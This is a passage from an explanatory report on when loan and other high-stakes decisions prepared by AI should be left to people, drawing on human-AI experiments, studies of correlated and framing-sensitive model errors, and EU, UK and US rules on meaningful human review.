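Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors cost a lender more than others. Suppose each of the nine needless interventions costs the bank £10,000 in lost profit, while each of the four corrections prevents a £100,000 loss. The officer then saves the bank a net £310,000 on those 100 applications despite lowering the pair's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about rare errors that do great harm, and suggest that researchers include the harm from each kind of error in their measures.

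A person working with AI can also decide worse than either would alone if the person counts the same evidence twice. Suppose an officer thinks a borrower is equally likely to keep or break its covenant, then reads the accounts and raises the probability of a breach to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI reads the same accounts and also reports 75%. If the officer treats this as independent evidence, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI used the same facts in the same way, its estimate adds no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 75%. Agreement between an officer and an AI is therefore weak evidence that they are right when both have read the same file, and weaker still when the officer has read only the AI's summary of it.

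### Why it can be better to divide the cases

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied such mistakes in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but did not receive the clinical history. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

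The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists but lacked useful information from the clinical history, so combining the AI with that history looked promising. An ideal statistical combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. When they saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard.

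To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(odds before seeing it)

Someone who combined the two sources correctly would give each a weight of 1 but count only the new part of the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own, although it came from the X-ray they had just read.

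These mistakes can lead a radiologist to change an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist reads one patient's X-ray and estimates a 60% probability of disease, while the AI estimates 30%. Because the AI's estimate is lower and based on the same image, the radiologist should probably lower theirs. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will count it as a further sign of disease. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises from 60% to about 67%.

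Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and let the choice depend on the AI's estimate. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate.

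Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists works because each gets the cases it handles best. When the AI's confidence was high, its advice often helped radiologists, but the AI did even better alone. Radiologists did better without its advice when its confidence was low. The most accurate division led to fewer errors than sending every case to an unaided radiologist, and it saved about $4.90 worth of reading time per patient.

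In *Radiology*, Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar have also called for a "division of labor" instead of routine AI assistance, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*. Rajpurkar was one of the experiment's researchers, so this is not an independent endorsement.

The experiment doesn't settle how hospitals should work, let alone banks. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division from their data but did not test it in practice. Radiologists who knew they received only the difficult cases might read them differently. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, the best division would show them the AI's estimate much more often.

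The AI also produced only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. A bank might reasonably hide an AI's uncertain recommendations from its officers, but the experiment is not evidence for hiding extracted figures with page references. Dividing cases also requires an AI that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and a language model's fluent wording does not indicate which those are.

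### Stock analysts and an AI analyst

Finance offers good evidence that people have knowledge that a model lacks. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022), Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI that used company reports, industry trends and economic data to predict share prices 12 months ahead. It beat 55.9% of the price targets that professional analysts issued between 2001 and 2018. *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Impact, 2023), a later article by the researchers, gives the figure as 54.5%.

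Much of the AI's advantage came from the analysts' predictable biases. When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to remove those biases, the AI beat the analysts in only 51.8% of comparisons. Analysts were more likely to beat the AI on companies that were smaller, had many intangible assets such as brands or patents, or were at risk of financial distress. The AI had the advantage when there was a lot of public information to process.

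Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs. The combined model beat the AI-only model in 55.8% of cases. It also avoided 76% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32% of the AI's, which matters in lending because a few very bad loans can cancel the profit on many good ones.

This is synergy, but a model did the combining, so no analyst had to decide when to trust the AI, which is the step where the radiologists went wrong. A bank could try something similar by having officers record their own risk rating before they see the AI's, then combining the two with a formula tested on past loans. But Agarwal and colleagues note that people may change what they report if they know that a system will combine it with the AI's estimate.

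### Lenders who can overrule a model

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each application to its automated system or to a human underwriter. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex, risky ones. A bank that automates the easy loans and leaves the hard ones to staff may therefore be automating the wrong ones, at least if the AI's data cover the hard cases well. The study did not test people and the machine deciding together.

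In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether lenders improve on a model when they have more freedom to depart from it. The 428 lenders were suppliers who let business customers pay later. All received a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer from the same AI model. A randomly chosen half also got a slider to move the limit up or down to reflect their own knowledge.

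Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among lenders with the slider. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. The extra discretion made no clear difference for listed companies or for private companies with social media accounts.

Discretion led to worse payment when many suppliers competed for the same customer. The lenders may have accepted this risk to win business, since new orders also rose much more in the group with the slider. If so, they had a goal that the model ignored, and the model's measure of success would be too narrow to judge them by. Lenders in both groups made the final decision and could depart from the model's advice to some extent, so Costello and colleagues did not test the model alone. Their experiment therefore shows a benefit from more discretion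 but does not show synergy.

These studies used older predictive systems. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a more recent one at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The system relies mainly on conventional machine learning but uses language models to analyse some of the information. It recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then speaks to the applicant for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

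For about 18,500 loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes to the AI's terms lowered profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. The changes raised profit on 52% of the loans, but the worst losses were much larger than the best gains. The average is weak evidence against the officers because Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned. They assumed that customers would have borrowed and repaid in the same proportions at the AI's higher interest rates.

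The AI had also recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so for most of them the main estimate uses terms on which the AI would not have lent. The data include only approved loans, so they omit any losses the officers avoided by refusing bad ones. The company had brought people back after a period of full automation because its AI was rejecting too many applicants.

Loan officers added more value when their notes mentioned facts that are hard to put into a model, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, were behind colleagues on approvals, or didn't know the borrower's industry. Their decisions were also slightly worse in the half hour before dinner. This suggests that the officer handling the packaging company's loan could help most by asking about things the files don't show,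 such as whether the company's largest customer plans to leave.

In mid-2024, the company began to judge its officers explicitly on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. Afterwards, the officers' use of such hard-to-model facts added more value. Most of the conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because the new policy required more careful thought.

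How a lender presents the AI's advice may also matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Questioning helps only if officers correct more errors than they introduce, according to the formula for combined accuracy.

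Giving a person the final say doesn't always make an AI's work worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study at a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The study did not find that bankers overrode the AI inefficiently, which is a common worry.

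## What reasons are there to leave the decision to a person?

On average, a person working with a strong AI decides less accurately than the AI alone, so accuracy is a weak argument for leaving decisions to people. There are six main reasons to do it anyway. Some depend on things AI can't do well yet, and others concern who has the right to choose and who must answer for the result. Few require a person to approve every case.

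### Someone has to choose between goals

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) distinguishes prediction from judgement. Prediction means using information you have to produce information you don't, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Judgement means working out how good or bad each possible result would be. In the paper's example, a bank can't tell whether a credit card payment is fraudulent. Before deciding whether to approve it, the bank needs to know how bad it would be to refuse a genuine payment or approve a fraudulent one. It can't work out either from the probability of fraud.

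In their model, the best action *x* is the one with the highest expected payoff:

Expected payoff of *x* = Σ P(*θ* | *s*) × *u*(*x*, *θ*)

The prediction is P(*θ* | *s*), the probability of each situation *θ* given the evidence *s*. The payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) from taking action *x* in that situation comes from judgement.

Suppose an AI estimates the packaging company's probability of default at 12%. If the bank would earn £100,000 from a repaid loan and lose £1 million on a default, the expected loss is £32,000, so the bank should refuse the loan. But if the bank values a repaid loan at £150,000, because it hopes to win the company's other business, the expected gain is £12,000. The prediction is the same in both cases, and nothing in the loan file shows which value is right. In an interview summarised in Euchner and Agrawal (2025), *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal argues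 that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

The best objection is that people can make this judgement in advance and write it into the software. Agrawal and colleagues accept this and give the example of self-driving vehicles, which work because someone has already decided what they should do in each situation. A bank that sets a maximum default probability for each type of loan has likewise settled much of the trade-off.

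In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the same economists treat generative AI as supplying some judgement itself. They also argue that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because better tools make good judgement more valuable. This result comes from a theoretical model, so it shows what could happen rather than what has happened in banks.

The need to choose between goals is therefore mainly a reason for people to set lending policy and to decide on loans that the policy doesn't settle. It is also a reason to check AI-written memos for statements that hide a trade-off, such as a statement that the borrower's debt is "acceptable".

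### People know things that no document records

An officer who visits the packaging company may learn that the owner is ill or that the largest customer has been talking to another supplier. At the Chinese small-business lender, officers added more value when their notes contained such facts.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described an extreme case in 1954. A formula might predict that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. However, people overrule formulas too often, for reasons that feel just as decisive but aren't. A review of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues (2000) found that experts did relatively worse against statistical rules when the evidence included interviews, which is where unrecorded information tends to come from.

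Once the officer has written down that the owner is ill, an AI can use that fact too. The officer's ability to learn such facts is therefore a strong reason for people to keep gathering information, but a weaker reason for them to make the final choice.

### Someone has to answer for the outcome

A loan officer has a reason to be careful, knowing that if a loan they approved fails, the bank can ask them to explain the decision and can withhold a bonus or a promotion. The bank can replace a model, but the prospect of being replaced doesn't make the model more careful.

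Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates evaluation from authorisation. Evaluation compares something with a standard, for example by scoring a loan application. Authorisation settles whether the grounds are good enough to commit an organisation's money. Hill suggests that AI could make evaluation much cheaper without making authorisation any cheaper. A firm might then check a proposal against 20 criteria instead of three. The argument is conceptual and doesn't rest on new data.

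The best objection to leaving the decision to a person is Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was careless, but Uber had also given one person the tedious job of watching a system that rarely needed help.

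A loan officer with ten minutes per memo is in a similar position. The officer's signature gives the bank someone to blame, even though the officer had no fair chance to find the missing notice clause. The objection shows that the bank may have chosen the wrong person to answer for the loan, not that nobody should. An officer can fairly answer for errors that meaningful review would have caught, meaning review by someone with the skill, information, time and authority to reject the AI's output. The managers who chose the software and set the ten-minute limit should answer for the rest.

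Accountability is a reason to leave decisions to a person, but it doesn't require a person to decide each loan. A senior manager can answer for thousands of automated decisions, as long as they can change or stop the system.

### Applicants need reasons and a way to appeal

Suppose the bank tells the packaging company that it refused the loan because one customer accounts for 40% of sales. The owner can then respond in ways that an unexplained refusal wouldn't allow, by pointing out a mistake, looking for more customers, or arguing that the standard is unfair.

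AI makes it harder to give reasons for a decision. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Black and colleagues on tasks where many models are equally accurate but disagree about particular people. If one such model would approve the packaging company and another would refuse it, the refusal depends partly on which model the bank happened to buy, and the owner couldn't accept or act on that as a reason.

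An AI's own explanation may not help either. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between gambles, with and without asking them to explain their choices. Asking for an explanation changed every model's choices to some extent. A bank that asks an AI to explain its recommendation may therefore get a different recommendation from the one it would have received without asking.

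But people also invent reasons after the fact, and a bank can test a model in ways it can't test an officer. It can run the application again with a notice period of 12 months instead of 90 days and see whether the recommendation changes. The result is probably better evidence of what mattered than an officer's memory.

The case for human appeals is stronger than the case for human explanations. An owner who thinks the system misread the customer contract needs a reviewer who is unlikely to misread it the same way, and the same model might well repeat its mistake. A bank could therefore automate many first decisions and keep people for appeals. But appeals correct only the errors that applicants notice, so an owner who never sees the AI's summary can't object to what it left out.

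### Some cases are too rare to test

A bank can test an AI on thousands of ordinary loans, but it may have only a few dozen files from the last banking crisis. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* independent test cases, the highest error rate *r* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a bank tests an AI system on 30 loan decisions and finds no errors, that result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the bank would need about 3,000 cases without an error. It may also have to wait years to learn whether each loan was a good one. When mistakes are easy to undo, an organisation can learn from using the system, but a lender can't easily recover money from a bankrupt company.

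Experts also have few cases to learn from, since an officer may have worked through only one crisis. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rarest cases may suit automation. If nobody can predict what will happen, the best choice is often a safe default, which software can follow as well as a person. Common cases also suit automation because people already know what to do. In their account, human judgement is most useful for cases in between, which are too unusual for anyone to have written a rule but predictable enough for a person to weigh the consequences.

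This argument requires a safe default and a system that can detect when to use it. Refusing a loan is usually safe for the bank, but it may bankrupt the borrower. Neither granting nor refusing an asylum claim is neutral. A language model's fluent wording also won't show that a case falls outside the range on which the model was tested.

Rare cases and irreversible outcomes are reasons to protect the decision and especially the action that follows it. The person may help more by slowing things down than by having better insight. For example, a day's delay before a bank releases money gives someone time to notice that the case is unusual.

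### Banks with the same model make the same mistakes

Suppose each of ten banks has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a sound company. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model on the same file, the chance could be as high as 10%. Sharing a model could also lead all the banks to underestimate the risk of the same industry and lend too much to it.

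The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misprice credit. This can happen even when each firm manages its own risks well. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less precise, independent evaluators would.

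Buying models from different companies helps less than it might seem to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI models and calculated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

Effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel provides only about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agreed.

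Other tests had similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

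Some of this agreement arises because some questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would otherwise expect. Two students who never meet will both fail the hardest exam questions, and they may choose the same wrong answer if it is especially tempting. We should therefore expect more agreement than random guessing would produce. But a lender that is harmed when everyone makes mistakes at once is harmed just as much if the cause is a hard question.

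People copy one another too, perhaps more than AI does. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments in which investors can follow either their own information or the crowd. The AI models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). But models that never see each other's decisions can still make the same mistake because they learned from similar text.

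Better AI might make shared errors more dangerous. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that moved the price towards the share's true value. The remaining parts were more alike among more capable models. The sample is small, since seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six.

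Ross and colleagues then simulated whole markets. Adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value, so acting alike helped as long as the traders' shared information was right. When every trader read commentary insisting that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Lending moves more slowly than trading, but banks also read the same credit reports and industry news as each other.

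Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms in Britain have not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threaten the whole financial system. She expects the risk to increase, potentially rapidly.

Shared errors usually start in the analysis or the recommendation, so having a person sign off at the end does little to prevent them. A loan officer who reads only the AI's memo will probably repeat its mistakes. One who also reads the accounts and talks to the borrower may make different mistakes from officers at other banks, and that independence is useful even if the officer is no more accurate than the model.

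### Does the wording change the AI's advice?

An adviser that changes its advice when only the wording changes isn't a reliable judge. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, finance, careers and legal rights. The prompts worded the same probability as a gain (a "60% chance of success") or as a loss (a "40% chance of not succeeding"), and the models answered yes, no or uncertain.

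The answer changed in 32.4% of cases. Of these changes, 98% were into or out of "uncertain", and the answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of all cases. In about 92% of the changes, the loss wording led to more cautious advice, turning "yes" into "uncertain" or "uncertain" into "no".

Changes in wording matter if a bank relies on abstention, in which an AI declines to answer and passes the case to a person. The AI might send an officer an application that describes the borrower as 60% likely to repay, but automatically refuse the same borrower when described as 40% likely to default. Borrowers also write many of the documents, so they choose much of the wording.

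Chance doesn't explain the result, because in a follow-up with three of the models, switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer 34% of the time, compared with only 7% for repeating the same wording. Stating both probabilities together cut the 34% to just under 7%, whereas telling the models to allow for the framing cut it only to 23%. A bank can get the larger reduction by using a template that states both probabilities. The advice would then be more consistent but not necessarily better, since most of the scenarios had no agreed right answer.

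A November study, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), found larger effects in a different task. It gave models problems such as choosing between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. When the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost, the share of runs in which a model chose the certain option fell by 27 to 79 percentage points.

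The models could also read up to four cards with more details about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 with four cards, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. More information therefore does not reliably narrow the gap. Most of the cards also favoured the certain option, which may explain part of GPT-4.1's improvement.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When the students read at most one card before deciding, the gap was 19 points, smaller than for any model without cards. But the students always saw the gain problems first, and the loss problems were about different topics, so the study can't show that people are steadier than AI. It also included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

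Reasoning models did much better in the tests by Ge and colleagues, where gain or loss wording had little effect on them. The wording affected conversational models more than it affected the 360 people in the same study. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady reasoning models in those tests, changed its advice in 33% of cases in the October study. This is probably because a model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated payoffs, but not to a question about a career or a treatment. If so, better reasoning will stabilise the arithmetic in a loan decision sooner than the judgement.

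Models are also sensitive to framing that doesn't involve probabilities. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts of medical, legal and moral cases the same but changed which values, time horizon or vivid details the description emphasised. Decisions changed in 28.6% of cases on average. Plain paraphrasing also changed between 11% and 23% of decisions, so framing explains only part of the effect, and the main tests used small models that are now old. The researchers also designed each framing to push the model away from its first choice, as a borrower would want to do if that choice was to refuse the loan.

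### Human judgement varies too

The disease problem comes from an experiment on people that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. 72% of participants chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, but only 22% did when it was about deaths. That 50-point gap is within the range of the models in the November study. Later experiments confirmed that people respond to framing, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

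Professionals also disagree with each other about identical files. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, so one underwriter might set a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700. These errors don't cancel out, because the company loses customers when it charges too much and money when it charges too little.

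The example comes from one firm, and lending officers may differ less if their bank gives them strict rules. Even so, a fair test of an AI's stability has to include a human comparison. If a bank finds that its AI gives a different answer in 10% of reworded files, it should give its officers both versions of the same files, several weeks apart, before concluding that people are more reliable.

Simple statistical rules also have a long record of matching or beating experts. Meehl reviewed early studies in 1954, and Grove and colleagues later found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average across 136 studies of medicine and human behaviour. The rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The two did about equally well in the rest.

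This record supports fixed formulas more than it supports language models. A formula always gives the same score for the same numbers, and that consistency is a large part of its advantage over people. A language model can respond to the tone of a document as a person would, and may change its answer when a borrower rewrites a paragraph. A bank could have a language model extract the figures and a tested formula calculate the risk. An officer would then handle what the formula leaves out.

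### What better AI would change

Better AI would weaken some reasons for human decisions much more than others.

| Reason | What better AI could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between goals | It could predict more accurately what a bank's directors would want | The directors would still have the right to choose, and to change their minds |
| Unrecorded information | It could interview borrowers and make better use of officers' notes | Some borrowers may tell a person they trust more than they tell software |
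| Answering for the outcome | There could be fewer bad loans to answer for | Somebody would still have to answer for them |
| Reasons and appeals | Explanations could match the real causes of a decision more closely | Applicants would still need an independent review |
| Rare cases | It could reason better about unfamiliar situations | A few past cases would still be too few to prove it |
| Shared errors | Each model could make fewer errors | The remaining errors could be more alike |

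The need for a person who knows things that aren't recorded is likely to weaken most as AI improves, because it depends on what the system can find out. The right to choose goals and the duty to answer for results don't depend on the system's ability. Even if it could perfectly predict what the directors would decide, they would not have made the decision.

But these lasting reasons support a smaller role for people than approving every loan. Hill notes that a policy can authorise actions in advance, so no one has to approve each one as it happens. The directors could set the trade-off between profit and risk once a year, name a manager to answer for the automated loans, and have a separate team hear appeals.

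Such a policy gives a great deal of power to whoever sets its thresholds. Suppose the bank approves loans automatically when the predicted probability of default is below 5%, refuses them above 15% and sends the rest to an officer. Raising the lower limit to 8% would take every loan between 5% and 8% away from the officers. The change might look like a technical adjustment, and the directors might never hear about it.

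## What do law and financial supervisors require of the person?

Few rules that apply to banks require a person to approve every decision an AI prepares. EU law gives individuals rights when a lender automates a decision about them, and it can treat an AI's output as the decision even if a person signs off afterwards. The newest guidance from American and international financial supervisors recommends closer human oversight as the possible harm grows, but it isn't binding. Where rules call for a human reviewer, the test is increasingly whether that person could really have rejected the AI's output.

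### When preparation becomes a decision

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that qualify, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, examining asylum claims, and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law. Developers must manage these systems' risks, test their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them.

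Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from past patterns of decisions, or carry out a task that only prepares for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives turning unstructured text into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and indexing, searching and translating files as examples of preparation. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

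The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances or reliability. Consumer credit scoring does this, so a developer can't avoid the high-risk rules by describing the score as preparation for a loan officer's decision.

The table applies these rules to a personal loan application. Its classifications are likely but not certain, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet and no court has settled where the boundaries lie.

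| Task | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the applicant's files by type | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Copying salary and rent into a template | Exempt | Structures the data without evaluating the applicant |
| Translating a foreign payslip | Exempt | Preparation |
| Summarising how well the applicant manages money | High-risk | Evaluates a person, so it is profiling |
| Calculating a credit score | High-risk | Profiling, and the annex names it |

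A summary that doesn't evaluate anyone but leaves something out is harder to classify. The preamble's assumption that preparatory work has very little effect on the assessment that follows is doubtful for summaries, because they often changed the conclusions of AI decision-makers in tests on company reports. A summarising tool designed for preparatory work could therefore still materially influence the outcome. The same problem would arise if an EU country used a tool like the Home Office's to summarise asylum interviews.

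These rules would not cover the packaging company's loan even if its bank were in the EU, because the annex covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies. But owners of small firms often guarantee loans personally. If the bank used AI to assess the owner's own finances, that use could count as high-risk.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant must still be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

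The leading case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general description. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's final step counted, applicants would lose much of their protection, because the bank usually couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

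The Court set no numerical test for when a decision draws strongly on a score. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level, its officers may be following the score automatically, or they may be examining each file and reaching the same conclusion. Their decisions in cases where the rest of the file contradicts the score would be better evidence of which they are doing.

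The ruling dealt with a numerical probability, so it is unclear whether it applies to AI-written memos. The Court's reasoning could plausibly cover a memo that ends with "refuse this loan", since that is fairly similar to a score. It is less likely to cover a memo that only reports facts, even if the memo's omissions determine the result.

The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use, whereas whether the SCHUFA ruling applies depends on what the lender does with the output. A bank could therefore turn a preparatory tool into an automated decision-maker without changing the software, if its officers stop reading anything but the tool's output.

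### What the EU asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the bank or other organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

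None of this requires a person to approve each credit score or loan. Lawmakers did require human confirmation for one use, identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. In general, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In courts, according to the preamble, people must still make the final decision.

Article 14 is also weak in practice because it requires that people be *able* to oversee a system but sets no minimum rate for detecting its errors. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggested that awareness of automation bias may not be enough.

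These duties were due to apply to the uses in the annex from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the SCHUFA ruling, which is based on the GDPR, in force since 2018.

### When is human review meaningful?

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who reads only an AI's memo will struggle to meet this last requirement, because the memo may omit some of the data.

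Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does, but people must be able to find out about a significant automated decision, contest it and get a person to intervene. A lender whose officers have no meaningful part in its decisions therefore owes applicants these safeguards, even if an officer signs every refusal.

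In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself. According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee's standard is that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

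The committee's view isn't law, and few banks would easily meet the standard it describes. An officer who opens the AI's memo first sees its selection of facts, and perhaps its conclusion, before reading the main documents. Officers would come closer to the standard if they read those documents first.

Crick proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. If any of these is missing, the person may only disguise the organisation's delegation of the decision to the machine. For example, the process would fail the contestability test if an officer had full authority to refuse the packaging company's loan and software that let them do so, but the owner had no way to challenge a mistake in the memo.

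### The American framework for bank examiners

In the United States, the main supervisory documents are guidance. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use generative AI and agents. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as federal agencies now do.

The framework fills a gap that regulators left in April 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, meaning the risk that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, excluded generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". A single loan can now fall under both the April guidance, which covers a statistical model that predicts default, and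 the November framework, which is aimed more at a language model that writes the credit memo.

The OCC groups 16 topics under six pillars:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it |
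| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls work |

Controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

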